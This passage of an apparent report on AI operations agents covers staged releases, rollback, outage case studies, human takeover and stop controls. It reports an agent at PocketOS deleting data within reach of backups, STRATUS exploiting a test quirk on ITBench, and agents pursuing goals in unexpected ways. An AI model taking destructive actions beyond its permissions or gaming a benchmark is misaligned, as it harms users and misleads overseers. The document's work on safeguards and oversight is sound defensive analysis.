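Let's Encrypt's systems should have survived losing that many machines. But in both data centres, the lost machines included the one running the program that tracks which database copy does which job. A misconfigured health check then shut down every program that used the databases. Staff ended the outage by getting the two tracking programs running again, either by rebooting the failed host or moving the program to a working one. Restoring the old setting would probably not have been enough, because the restart command had caused the damage.

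One machine in one data centre would have been a much better first group. It would have revealed the fault in the command, and the second data centre would have kept working whatever happened in the first.

### How to run a staged release

The release software, rather than the agent, should control each of these steps:

1. **Choose the first group.** It should be small but include every important type of machine and customer. The December fault affected only customers who used both Cloudflare's older traffic software and a particular set of firewall rules. A first group without any of them would have looked healthy.
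2. **Measure its health.** The software compares errors, response times and completed tasks in the first group with those in the rest of the system over the same period. Comparing them with yesterday's figures could confuse a busy hour with a fault. At least one measurement should come from outside, as in an outcome check.
3. **Wait long enough.** Suppose a fault breaks one request in 1,000. The group must handle about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of even one failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At 100 requests a minute, that takes half an hour. Telling the fault apart from ordinary errors takes longer.
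4. **Stop at a limit set in advance.** The release might stop if the group's error rate is twice that of other users for two minutes. Missing measurements should also stop it, since a broken monitor otherwise looks like good news.
5. **Roll back automatically.** The software restores the last working version and repeats the outside check. It should then block the agent from releasing the same change until a person has looked at it.

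An agent can usefully propose the first group and the health measures, because it may know which services a change affects. It should not be able to alter either once the release has started.

### Thirty minutes for everyone or for 1%

Suppose a service has one million users and a bad change makes it unusable for 30 minutes before a rollback. The harm depends on how far the change had spread.

| How the operator released the change | Users who lost service | User-minutes lost |
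|---|---|---|
| To everyone at once | 1,000,000 | 30 million |
| To 1%, where the fault was caught after 30 minutes | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| To 1% for 30 minutes, then to 10%, where the fault was caught after another 30 | 100,000 | 3.3 million |

Catching the fault in the first group reduces the harm a hundredfold. In the last row, the first 10,000 users lose an hour each and the next 90,000 lose half an hour, which is about a ninth of the harm from releasing to everyone at once.

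These savings depend on the health measures. Suppose every bad change causes 300,000 user-minutes of harm in the first group, and one in ten goes undetected and causes another 30 million. The average harm is 0.3 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.3 million user-minutes, almost all of it from the undetected changes. Shrinking the first group from 1% to 0.1% lowers the average only to about 3.0 million, while halving the share of bad changes that go undetected lowers it to 1.8 million. A team that already releases to 1% first should usually improve its health measures before making the group any smaller.

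Waiting does much more harm during an outage. If all one million users have already lost service and the repair is correct, a 30-minute trial on 1% of them prolongs the outage for the others by a total of nearly 30 million user-minutes. A short trial is still worthwhile, because a wrong repair can make the outage longer. Cloudflare's engineers ran a short trial in November, when they tested the old file first and sent it everywhere within about six minutes.

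### Faults that appear weeks later

A fault can pass every stage if nothing triggers it while people are watching. Google's faulty code ran for two weeks without causing harm, and Bazel's deleted DNS record caused no trouble for almost four weeks. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that one of the two bugs Microsoft blamed for its email outage of 12 November 2026 had gone undetected for three months.

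It is better to trigger possible faults early than to wait longer at each stage, because month-long waits would also delay every good change. Google could have sent policies with missing or strange values to the first region after releasing the new code there. Bazel could have forced a trial renewal, with fresh proof of control for every name, as soon as it deleted the DNS record. When changing a machine, the operator can restart it during the first stage, since some faults appear only when software reloads its settings.

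These tests cover only the triggers somebody has thought of. To investigate failures from other triggers, an agent needs a searchable record of old changes, which the operator must keep. An agent that considers only the past day's changes might blame the policy that set off Google's crash and never look at the code from two weeks earlier. Removing the policy might end that outage, but the next policy with blank fields could cause another.

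Rollback also becomes harder with time. After two weeks, other software may depend on the new version, or the new version may have saved data in a format the old one cannot read. An off-switch for a single feature usually stays usable longer, because it leaves everything else in place.

### What rollback cannot reverse

Some actions cannot be undone. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) cites a scheme that classifies an agent's actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. An idempotent action has the same result however often the agent repeats it. A compensable action cannot be undone, but a second action can make up for it, as a refund does for a wrong charge.

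For deletion, the simplest substitute for a rollback is a delay. The system makes the data unavailable immediately but keeps it for, say, 35 days, so that even a monthly job that still needs the data should fail before the data is erased. A wrong deletion then causes an ordinary outage, which the operator can end by making the data available again. The delay takes extra storage and does not suit data that the law requires the company to erase quickly. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or erase the data early.

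Backups protect against a deletion that gets past the delay, but only if the agent cannot reach them, and at PocketOS it could. A safer backup sits in a separate account, under a login that the agent never handles, and nobody can overwrite it for a fixed period. A restore recovers only the records that existed when the backup was made, so a company that backs up once a day can lose up to 24 hours of new records.

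Nobody can recall data that has left the company. If an agent posts a password publicly, the operator can change it, but a leaked customer list can't be made private again. The controls therefore have to apply before sending. An outgoing queue could hold messages for ten minutes and send the first 20 of a large mailing before the rest, giving a person time to stop it. The agent should have no way to send secret data outside the company.

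Operators can stage certificate expiry by giving servers separate certificates with different expiry dates, although they can't postpone or reverse the dates themselves. For example, one server out of 20 could have a certificate that expires ten days before the others. If renewal has stopped everywhere and every alert has failed, that server breaks first, and the team has ten days to renew the other 19 certificates, provided that it checks each server separately.

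Even reversible actions are harder to undo when one task combines several. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that in a single task an agent may edit files, write to a database, change settings and call a web service, and that some of these systems keep no earlier versions. The paper proposes giving each task an identifier that every system records with its changes. To undo the task, the operator's software would restore the earlier version where one exists and run a compensating action elsewhere.

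Undoing changes is harder when agents work in parallel. If one agent raises the number of servers from 10 to 12 and a second raises it to 15, undoing the first agent's task by restoring the old value would also erase the second agent's change, and the service could run short of capacity. The record of changes also needs to survive a crash. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* observes that earlier undo systems for agents keep this record inside the program that made the changes, so if that program fails, the instructions for undoing its work could be lost.

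### STRATUS, an agent that undoes failed repairs

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built rollback into the rules of an operations agent. The system has separate agents for detecting a fault, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing the repair. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

The undo rule relies on a severity score, a weighted sum of the number of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. A complete crash counts as infinite severity. Each attempt at a repair then works as follows:

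1. The repair agent records the state of the system and its severity score.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. It calculates the score again.
4. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands in the opposite order.
5. If the fault remains, the repair agent can try another plan, up to a limit of nine retries.

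In one of the paper's examples, the agent tries to install a faulty version of a program. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent restores the original state and the score returns to 15. In another, severity rises from 12 to 18 while the agent moves work off a machine and then falls to 9, so the changes stay. Judging each command separately would have stopped this repair halfway.

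Chen and colleagues prove that severity never ends up higher than it started if only one agent can make changes at a time, every undo restores the earlier state exactly, and each plan has a limited length. To help meet the second condition, the software blocks actions it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it counts only the states before and after each plan, while users also experience what happens in between, such as the rise from 15 to 30. The proof also assumes that nothing changes while the agents are only reading, although a real fault can get worse on its own. The score can miss damage too. A repair that clears every alert but loses a day's orders would count as a success and would not be undone. The paper acknowledges that exact undo is difficult for application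 data and outside systems, and that its rules may not catch every destructive command.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the 13 repair tasks in AIOpsLab, the set of practice incidents that Yang and colleagues later used for AOI. They also removed parts of the system to measure what undo contributes. All these results come from tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

| Version | Tasks solved | Average time per task |
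|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries with undo (full system) | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

The best of the other agents tested with the same model solved six of the 13 tasks. Retrying helped very little unless the system first undid the failed attempt, presumably because each wrong repair left a new problem behind. This is good evidence for undo, although 13 tasks is a small sample. A stronger model that usually finds the right repair on its first try would gain less from undo.

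Results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are less convincing. STRATUS solved 9 of 18 repair tasks (50%), against 9.2% for the reference agent. But in eight tasks it took advantage of a quirk in the test, in which restarting a failed component removed the fault. Chen and colleagues say that restarting may not fix real faults such as a wrong setting or broken hardware. If all eight tasks are among the nine successes, only one repair did not depend on the quirk.

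The retries would also do more harm in production than in a test, because each failed attempt could disturb users for several minutes. STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the AIOpsLab tasks and at least five times on more than 30%. An operator could adopt the undo rule but allow only one or two attempts, try each on a small group first, and call a person if they fail.

### The patch outages of November 2026

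Within one week in mid-November 2026, customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had trouble with banking services, and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked both the NSA and bank outages to botched security patches. AI models had found the security flaws, and organisations were hurrying to fix them before attackers with similar models could exploit them.

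Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work on patches alongside 3,000 of its own staff. Its chief executive later blamed the recent glitches on security patching in real time (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

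The evidence for a shared cause is incomplete. Warner called the assessment preliminary and did not publicly identify individual systems. The NSA said only that service had deteriorated during scheduled routine maintenance, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026). A bad patch could explain that, but the NSA did not confirm one. Chase blamed an internal software bug. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, also reports three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five, although users filed more problem reports that week than in any other week of the year. Hurried patches probably contributed to some of the outages but may not explain all of them.

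People in the industry disagreed about whether better work could have prevented the patch failures. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, called them "a failure of implementation". Shah said an AI tool can find a flaw in seconds without knowing what else the repair will break, and the person who approves the patch sees only the recommendation. Jeff Collins of the technology company WanAware similarly argued that testing and release safeguards still run at human speed.

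Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the disruption a necessary phase. Staff cannot fully test every patch because there are so many, and attackers may exploit the flaws while testing continues. Steinhauer expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as organisations repair the underlying software. He compares the outages to closing a bridge to repair it before it collapses.

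A calculation supports part of Steinhauer's case. If each patch has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, an organisation that installs 170 of them has about a 16% chance of at least one failure. With 1,400 patches, the chance is about 75%, even if the staff are just as careful. Some increase in failed patches was therefore hard to avoid.

Even an urgent patch can usually go to a few machines for half an hour before it reaches the rest, so a failed patch does not have to take down a whole bank. The extra risk of attack in that time is small unless attackers are already using the flaw it fixes. Smaller batches would also help, because staff who install 50 patches at once may not know which one to remove. The published accounts do not describe how the banks or the NSA released their patches, so it is unclear whether they skipped these steps or took them and still missed the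 fault.

Security patches also complicate automatic rollback, because restoring the old version brings the flaw back. Before an agent releases such a patch, the operator should decide what will protect the system if the patch fails. For example, the agent could switch off the vulnerable feature or block outside access to it while engineers correct the patch.

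## Taking over when automatic repair makes an outage worse

Rollback helps most when a recent change caused the fault and the rest of the system is healthy. In three large outages, automatic responses that normally protect a service prolonged or spread the failure, and engineers had to take over. Those responses came from ordinary programs rather than AI agents, but they included restarting, adding servers and moving traffic, which an operations agent would usually try first.

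### Epic Games, 6 April 2021

Epic Games, the company behind Fortnite, used one certificate on hundreds of internal services. It expired at noon UTC, according to the company's own account, *Expiration Date 4-6-2021*. Nobody had switched on automatic renewal for it, and the company's certificate monitor did not cover its internal domain. Players could not log in, and some of the tools staff needed for the repair also stopped working.

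Epic's staff confirmed the cause within 12 minutes and had a new certificate after 37 minutes. It spread to the services automatically over the next 15 minutes. But Epic did not fully recover until 17:35, almost five hours after it obtained the new certificate, because the outage had caused two more faults.

The first was in the Epic Games Launcher, the program through which players buy and start games. Like Google's Service Control, the launchers on players' computers did not wait longer after each failed attempt, and a second bug made them keep retrying until they got an answer. A program that retries every ten seconds makes 360 attempts in an hour, while one that starts at ten seconds and doubles its wait each time makes eight. At 12:46, as other services were recovering, the launcher service received 28 times its normal number of requests, and new connections rose to 3,200 times their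 normal peak.

Automatic scaling, which starts more servers when traffic rises, enlarged the service by 250%. This did not help, because each new server immediately filled the table in which it tracks open connections and began to lose data. An alarm for this condition fired, but its description did not explain the consequences, so the team suspected a storage system that was failing only because of the lost data. Staff then tried to limit traffic with a firewall, but their rules let too much through. They finally succeeded by diverting traffic at the load balancers, raising the connection limit and letting players back in gradually. The launcher service started to recover at 15:12.

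The Epic Games Store then automatically added servers to handle the returning players. A misconfigured release the day before, unrelated to the certificate, had put the wrong version of the store where automatic scaling would pick it up, so the new servers sent out pages that referred to missing files. Every server carried the same version label, so staff could not find the mismatch by comparing labels. They found it about an hour after the first reports by fetching pages directly from the new servers.

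Epic Games points out that the longer the first outage lasted, the more launchers fell into the faulty retry pattern. Repairing the certificate within ten minutes might have prevented the day's later problems. This supports fast automatic repair, since one fault can lead to two more during the wait for a person.

### AWS, 19–20 October 2025

DynamoDB is an Amazon database service on which many other Amazon services depend. A program called the planner regularly works out which load balancers should receive its traffic. Three copies of a second program, the enactor, apply these plans by updating DNS, so that updates continue if one copy fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of the copies conflicted in the Northern Virginia region:

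1. One enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile the planner produced many newer plans, and another enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The slow enactor reached the service's main address and replaced the newest plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
4. The fast enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes very old plans. One of them was now the plan in use, so every address disappeared from the DNS record.

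The deletion also prevented any enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the error by hand. They identified DNS as the source after 50 minutes and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

By then a system that manages the physical servers behind customers' virtual machines had lost its registrations for many of them. It tried to renew them all, but there were so many that registrations timed out before it could finish, which created more work. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers tried several measures before limiting incoming work and restarting some of the system's machines, which cleared the queues.

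New virtual machines could then start, but their network settings arrived late. Automatic health checks tested them too early and wrongly classed working equipment as faulty. The system removed that equipment from service, then put it back when the next check passed. This repeated switching overloaded the health checks and triggered a wider automatic failover (a switch to backup equipment), which removed more capacity. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 Pacific time. At 9:36, engineers turned off automatic failover and the connection errors stopped. They turned it back on that afternoon, when the rest of the system had recovered. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours in total.

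An operations agent could easily repeat the slow enactor's mistake. It might check the system's state, investigate for ten minutes, and then make a change that was right when the investigation began but no longer is. The platform can prevent this by checking, at the moment of the change, that the setting still has the value the agent last read, and rejecting the change if it doesn't.

### Microsoft, 12 November 2026

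Microsoft's outage disrupted email, Teams and many other services for almost 24 hours, from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a consultancy's summary of the final report. Its severity varied by region and over time.

The defect came from a July update to the gateway servers that connect users to the services. Under heavy load, tasks inside a server competed for the same internal lock until the server ran out of processing power and memory. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft had run its load tests mainly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where tasks compete less for the lock. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

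Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had shifted to the gateways that handle email, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal. Its preliminary report had attributed the reduced capacity, a loss of nearly 14%, to an unrelated problem the day before. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) adds that a routine rerouting of traffic malfunctioned that day. Both versions could describe the same maintenance going wrong, but that is a guess.

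When a server stopped responding, the service automatically moved its traffic to healthy servers, which then hit the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Those that came back received the waiting traffic and failed again.

Suppose 100 servers normally run at 60% of capacity, and a defect makes any server fail above 75%. If maintenance takes out 14 servers and total traffic rises by a tenth, the remaining servers run at about 77% and start to fail. Each server that fails adds to the load on the others, so this kind of failure speeds up, which is why early action matters.

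| Servers still working | Load on each | Share of requests to refuse to get back to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | 77% | 2% |
| 43 | 153% | 51% |
| 20 | 330% | 77% |

Refusing one request in fifty at the start would have kept every remaining server working, but once half of them have failed, the operator has to refuse half of all requests. Operators therefore need a tested way to refuse or delay traffic, and a limit on how much traffic the automation can move before a person reviews the situation. AWS is now building such a limit for its load balancers.

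Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery for such a broad failure, and normal rollback could not quickly reverse a change from months earlier. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a message in which the company admitted during the outage that its actions "have not provided the anticipated relief". At the time, engineers were isolating some of the servers, restarting the affected parts and returning traffic to them before trying this more widely. They eventually wrote an update that restored the old behaviour of the faulty code.

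All three companies had automation that worked well when a few parts failed and the others had spare capacity. Moving traffic off a bad server is sensible if the next server is healthy. An agent that had seen restarts and traffic shifts succeed hundreds of times would have good reason to choose them again, but in these outages that choice would probably have been wrong.

### Tane and Hochstein on agents as first responders

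Boris Tane, who is building a company in this field, wants agents to answer every alert first. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), he argues that on-call work exists to ration human attention. Teams set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they miss small signs of trouble, and many of the alerts that do wake someone need no action. An agent could investigate thousands of weak signals, close the false alarms, fix what it can, and page an engineer only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already collected.

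Hochstein, who also wrote about the Bazel outage, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). Hochstein agrees that agents will resolve many incidents. Agents are useful because they are control systems complex enough to handle a wide range of faults, but that complexity also makes their behaviour hard to predict. Hochstein also cites a recent security incident in which agents pursued their goals in ways people had not expected.

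Hochstein expects that agents will face an incident too hard for them, try to repair it anyway, and make it worse. People would join only after several failed attempts, and would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents kept making changes. Hochstein gives no example of this happening. The AWS outage is a partial precedent, because engineers had to work out how several automatic systems were affecting one another and switch one of them off.

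The two writers disagree mainly about whether an agent can tell when it can't fix an incident. Tane's plan depends on that judgment, because the agent decides when to page someone. Epic's records suggest that the judgment will often be difficult. The store's version labels were wrong and the launcher's symptoms pointed to the wrong system, which misled experienced engineers. An agent reading the same data could well have diagnosed a familiar overload and added servers.

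The details of Tane's proposal are more cautious than its slogans. Tane recommends that an investigation usually end in a pull request, a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects. Tane also advises teams to start with one noisy alert and read-only access, then compare the agent's conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. This is a good test of whether an agent can handle routine alerts, but if a team has one severe outage a year, a two-week trial has only about a 4% chance of including it.

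The harm from one rare failure can outweigh the benefit of many routine repairs. Suppose an agent handles 500 small incidents a year, each affecting 1% of users, and ends each one 20 minutes sooner than a person would. That saves an average of 100 minutes of outage per user (500 × 20 × 0.01). If the agent then prolongs a single service-wide outage by more than 100 minutes, it has done more harm than good that year. Tane's case is therefore strong for investigation and for small, reversible repairs, but for repairs that affect the whole service, its strength depends on how quickly people can take over.

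### Can an agent clean up after itself?

Hochstein's scenario would be less worrying if agents could recognise and contain their own mistakes. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system for this. An operator writes rules in plain language, each with three parts: a trigger (the tool whose use activates the rule), a check (what counts as an incident) and a remedy (what to do about it). One rule, triggered whenever the agent runs Python code, checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, the agent must delete the copy and look for others.

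The agent runs the check after each step. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy and abandons its original task. It then writes a second kind of rule, which blocks similar plans before they run. In an operations agent, abandoning the task would prevent a long series of failed repairs, and the new rule would make the agent less likely to try the same bad repair the next night.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system with OpenAI's GPT-5 model on coding agents, web-browsing agents, and agents that handle objects in a simulated home. They report success rates above 90% for detecting incidents, repairing them where repair was possible, and preventing repeats. But repair was not possible in 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online, so the system could only try to prevent a repeat. These 18 categories account for 445 of the 567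 coding incidents, or 78%.

The checks were also slow. They took 7 to 12 seconds on average and began only after the agent had acted, so they could not have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. They also made harmless tasks take at least 40% longer. They raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, though that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%.

For operations work, the weakest part of the design is its reliance on the agent's own judgement. An agent that has misdiagnosed an outage may also misjudge whether its repair made things worse. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this reliance and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person. None of their tests involved a live service with a fault already under way. An operator could reasonably use such rules as an extra safeguard, but the agent should not be the one deciding whether to stop.

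### Bainbridge on the people who take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on chemical plants, steelworks and aircraft to argue that automation tends to leave people the hardest cases. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify, and operators have to handle the rest, including faults that nobody foresaw.

Automation leaves operators less able to handle the cases it can't. Manual skill fades without use, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Someone who takes over suddenly also has no current picture of the system. Bainbridge noted that plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. An agent that restarts a leaking service every night would hide the leak in this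 way. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

The Bazel outage fits this argument well. After more than two years of automatic renewal, staff struggled to install a certificate by hand. The holiday could also explain their difficulty, but if the team had practiced regularly, more than one person would probably have known the system, and somebody would have noticed the outdated instructions.

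Epic's staff still handled this certificate's renewal themselves, and they replaced it in 37 minutes. The comparison with Bazel seems to support Bainbridge, but it is not a fair test of the effect of practice, because Epic also had a team on duty around the clock, more than 25 people working on the incident within 40 minutes, and an Amazon tool that distributed the new certificate automatically. Automatic renewal would have prevented the outage.

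Bainbridge's other point, about the hardest cases, fits the Epic outage better. The rest of the repair took almost five hours. The difficult parts were a retry pattern that appeared only after long failures and a wrong version that appeared only after heavy scaling. Practice renewing certificates would not have helped with either. Staff needed general skills, such as reducing traffic quickly and checking what a server sends instead of relying on its label.

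These records support more training for people, but not less automation. They also suggest that the operator should plan the handover before the agent starts work, because the person who takes over will have little recent practice and no time to prepare.

### How many repairs the agent may attempt

A failed repair is evidence that the agent has misunderstood the fault. Suppose 80% of incidents are familiar, and each repair attempt has a 75% chance of succeeding. The other 20% are unfamiliar, and each attempt has a 5% chance. The agent cannot tell in advance which kind of incident it is dealing with.

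| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the fault is unfamiliar | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 61% |
| 1 | 49% | 41% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% |
| 3 | 93% | 10% |

These figures support a first repair attempt but not a third. After two failures, the agent is probably facing the kind of incident that Hochstein fears, and each further attempt adds another change for people to untangle. A limit of two attempts seems reasonable for low-risk, reversible repairs, but one is better if a failed attempt would noticeably disturb users. An agent may repeat the same misdiagnosis, so real attempts are not independent, and the chance of success probably falls faster than the table shows.

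The broker that checks the agent's requests should enforce the limit and count attempts per service rather than per alert. One fault can set off twenty alerts. If each alert starts its own agent with two attempts, the service could receive forty changes.

The broker should page an engineer after the first failure rather than the last. The engineer then has time to read the evidence while the agent makes its second attempt or continues investigating, much as Bainbridge's plant operators had time to prepare because they arrived early. If the second attempt works, the engineer still gets some practice, though the page may cost the team some sleep.

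### Stopping the agent and freezing other changes

The person taking over needs to be sure first that nothing else is changing the system. A stop control should work outside the agent, by making the broker refuse every new change and cancelling the agent's credentials for making changes. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, because the message may arrive in the middle of a task or the agent may fail to follow it. The control should cover all agents at once, since a second agent could respond to the same alerts. Read-only access can continue, because the agent can still help search logs.

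Stopping an agent halfway through a repair can also do harm. If it has moved data off one machine but not yet started the replacement, an abrupt stop leaves the service short of capacity. The control should therefore block new commands immediately, list the ones still running, and let the engineer decide whether to finish or reverse each one.

Releases, scheduled jobs, scaling and failover, like the agent, can change the system automatically while people are trying to understand it. During an Azure outage on 29 October 2025, Microsoft blocked further configuration changes to stop a faulty configuration from spreading, then restored the last good version in phases and began recovering machines by hand, as CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports.

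A complete freeze can also stop automation that users need. Turning off failover helped AWS because the failover was removing healthy equipment, but in an ordinary hardware fault it would leave users connected to a failed machine. Epic's store needed more servers on the day of its outage, but not ones with the wrong version. A sensible default is to freeze everything that changes software or settings, and to give the person leading the response separate switches for scaling and failover. That person also needs to know which switch to try. AWS's engineers turned failover off 2 hours and 44 minutes after monitoring detected the problem, and they probably spent part of that time working out that failover was to blame.

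Each freeze needs an expiry time and an owner. A freeze also stops certificate renewal, so if nobody lifts it, the first 47-day certificates would expire about 16 days after it began and could cause another outage.

### What the person taking over needs

The engineer needs a short, chronological record of what the agent has done. For each change, it should give the time, the old and new values, the agent's stated reason, whether the change is still in effect, and how to reverse it. The broker already logs every request, so it should write this record and include what is actually running. At Epic, the two versions had matching labels, but a fingerprint calculated from the store's files would have differed between them.

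With this list, the engineer can often start by reversing the agent's changes, from newest to oldest, so that only the original fault remains. But a change should stay if it is keeping part of the service running or if reversing it would cause a second surge of traffic.

Emergency access has to work when normal access does not. During the AWS outage, some customers had trouble signing in to the management console for about an hour and a half, and customers could not open or view support cases for almost three hours. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but a program that supplied account data sent invalid answers. The site would have bypassed the program if the program had failed outright. In Microsoft's outage, administrators lost access to the dashboards of Intune, its tool for managing company devices.

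An operator should therefore keep at least two emergency accounts that don't depend on the usual login system, network or certificates. Their passwords should be stored where staff can reach them during an outage but the agent can't. Any use of the accounts should alert the whole team. Someone should log in with each account every month and make a harmless change, since an account that can log in may still lack the necessary permissions. More than one person should be able to authorise the use of these accounts, including on public holidays.

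The instructions also need regular testing. A colleague who did not write them should follow them on a test system at least every few months, and after any major change to the service. An agent can help by comparing the instructions with the current configuration and proposing corrections, but a person still has to try them to confirm that people can follow them. The instructions should also cover what to do after the first repair, including how to refuse traffic, let it back in gradually, and restart systems that all depend on one database.

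### How often to practise

A team can work out how many drills it needs from the practice it has lost. Suppose eight engineers used to share 200 incidents a year, or 25 each. If an agent now resolves 95% of them, ten remain, or little more than one each. For each engineer to practice four times a year, the team needs 32 practice turns. Real incidents provide ten, so drills must provide the other 22. With two engineers in each drill, the team needs 11 drills a year, or about one a month.

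A useful drill starts in the middle of a failed repair, as a real takeover would. One engineer plants a fault in a test system and makes two plausible but wrong changes in the agent's name. The pair on duty then receive the page. The organiser measures how long they take to:

- stop the agent and freeze other automatic changes;
- list the agent's changes that are still in effect;
- log in with an emergency account;
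- reduce traffic to a level the system can handle;
- restore the service and confirm it from outside.

Some drills should take away a tool that people expect to have, such as the chat system or the main dashboard, because a real outage may disable it. Others should include one false reading, like Epic's version labels.

Drills can't reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, a limit Bainbridge recognised in simulator training. They can teach general methods for unfamiliar faults, and they reveal expired passwords and missing permissions when these do no harm. The team can get more realistic practice by limiting the agent to read-only access one day a month and handling real incidents itself. Repairs may be slower that day, so the team should choose a quiet period and let the agent take over again if an incident becomes serious and the team already trusts the repair.

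## Why operators resist automation and why they trust it too much

Epic Games and Bazel each had one of two safeguards against certificate expiry and had put off setting up the other. Epic already had the systems for automatic renewal, and staff had identified the work earlier in 2021, but nobody prioritized it. Instead, the company relied on a monitor that did not cover the certificate. Epic later concluded that "we believed that we were more protected than we actually were".

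Bazel had the opposite gap. Its certificate renewed automatically for more than two years, while setting up expiry alerts, a task left over from an earlier outage, stayed on a to-do list. Neither Bazel nor Epic explains its gap. A plausible reason is that each team's existing safeguard made the missing one seem less urgent.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Bazel's certificate had renewed about 16 times before the outage. Even if each renewal had a one-in-six chance of failing, there would have been about a 5% chance of 16 successes in a row. Those successes also came before the team deleted the DNS record, so they were very weak evidence that the next renewal would work.

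### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) sorts the ways people deal with automation into four kinds, all of which appear in the certificate records.

| Kind | Meaning | Certificate example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | People turn automation on or off as the work requires | CyberFOX staff installed a certificate by hand after the automatic import failed |
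| Misuse | People rely on automation more than they should | Bazel relied on automatic renewal with no expiry alert |
| Disuse | People neglect automation that would help | Epic left automatic renewal off |
| Abuse | Designers or managers automate a task without considering the people who must work with the result | Google's renewal system failed repeatedly for a month without notifying Bazel |

Parasuraman and Riley argued that "abuse" of automation, by which they meant careless design, not malice, can lead to both misuse and disuse. Bazel's case fits this argument, because staff who aren't told about failures will probably assume there are none.

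Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that people's trust in automation should match what it can do. Over-trust leads to misuse and under-trust to disuse. They add that trust should be specific, differing between parts of a system and changing when the system changes.

Suppose an operations agent diagnoses 95% of memory faults correctly but only 60% of DNS faults, and four in five faults are memory faults. Its overall score is 88%. An engineer who relies on that figure for both kinds of fault will trust the agent too little on memory and far too much on DNS.

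### What people do after seeing a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments on how people choose between a statistical model and human judgement. In one, participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts and how far off they were. All then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. Roughly two thirds of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with roughly a quarter of those who had.

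The model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants', but even people who could compare the errors mostly preferred their own forecasts. They seem to have forgiven their own mistakes more readily than the model's.

An operations team could easily react the same way. After one failed automatic renewal, it might go back to renewing by hand, even though manual renewal fails more often. But the experiment does not show that abandoning automation after an error is always a mistake. A bad forecast does about the same harm whether a person or an algorithm makes it. When an agent deletes a database, the team learns about a kind of failure that the agent's average success rate would hide, and withdrawing its write access is then reasonable.

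### False alarms and ignored alerts

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied how people respond to unreliable alarms. Participants worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real.

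Answering only as large a share of alerts as turn out to be real is a poor strategy. If one alert in four is real and staff answer a quarter of them at random, they miss three quarters of the real ones on average. Staff should answer every alert if missing a real one does much more harm than an unnecessary check, and if it doesn't, the alert probably shouldn't exist.

Evidence from real work is more encouraging. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 collision alerts in American air traffic control, 45% of which were false. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that nobody acted on, but they found no sign that controllers were ignoring real alerts or responding late. Controllers could see the aircraft for themselves and had often changed a flight path before the alert sounded.

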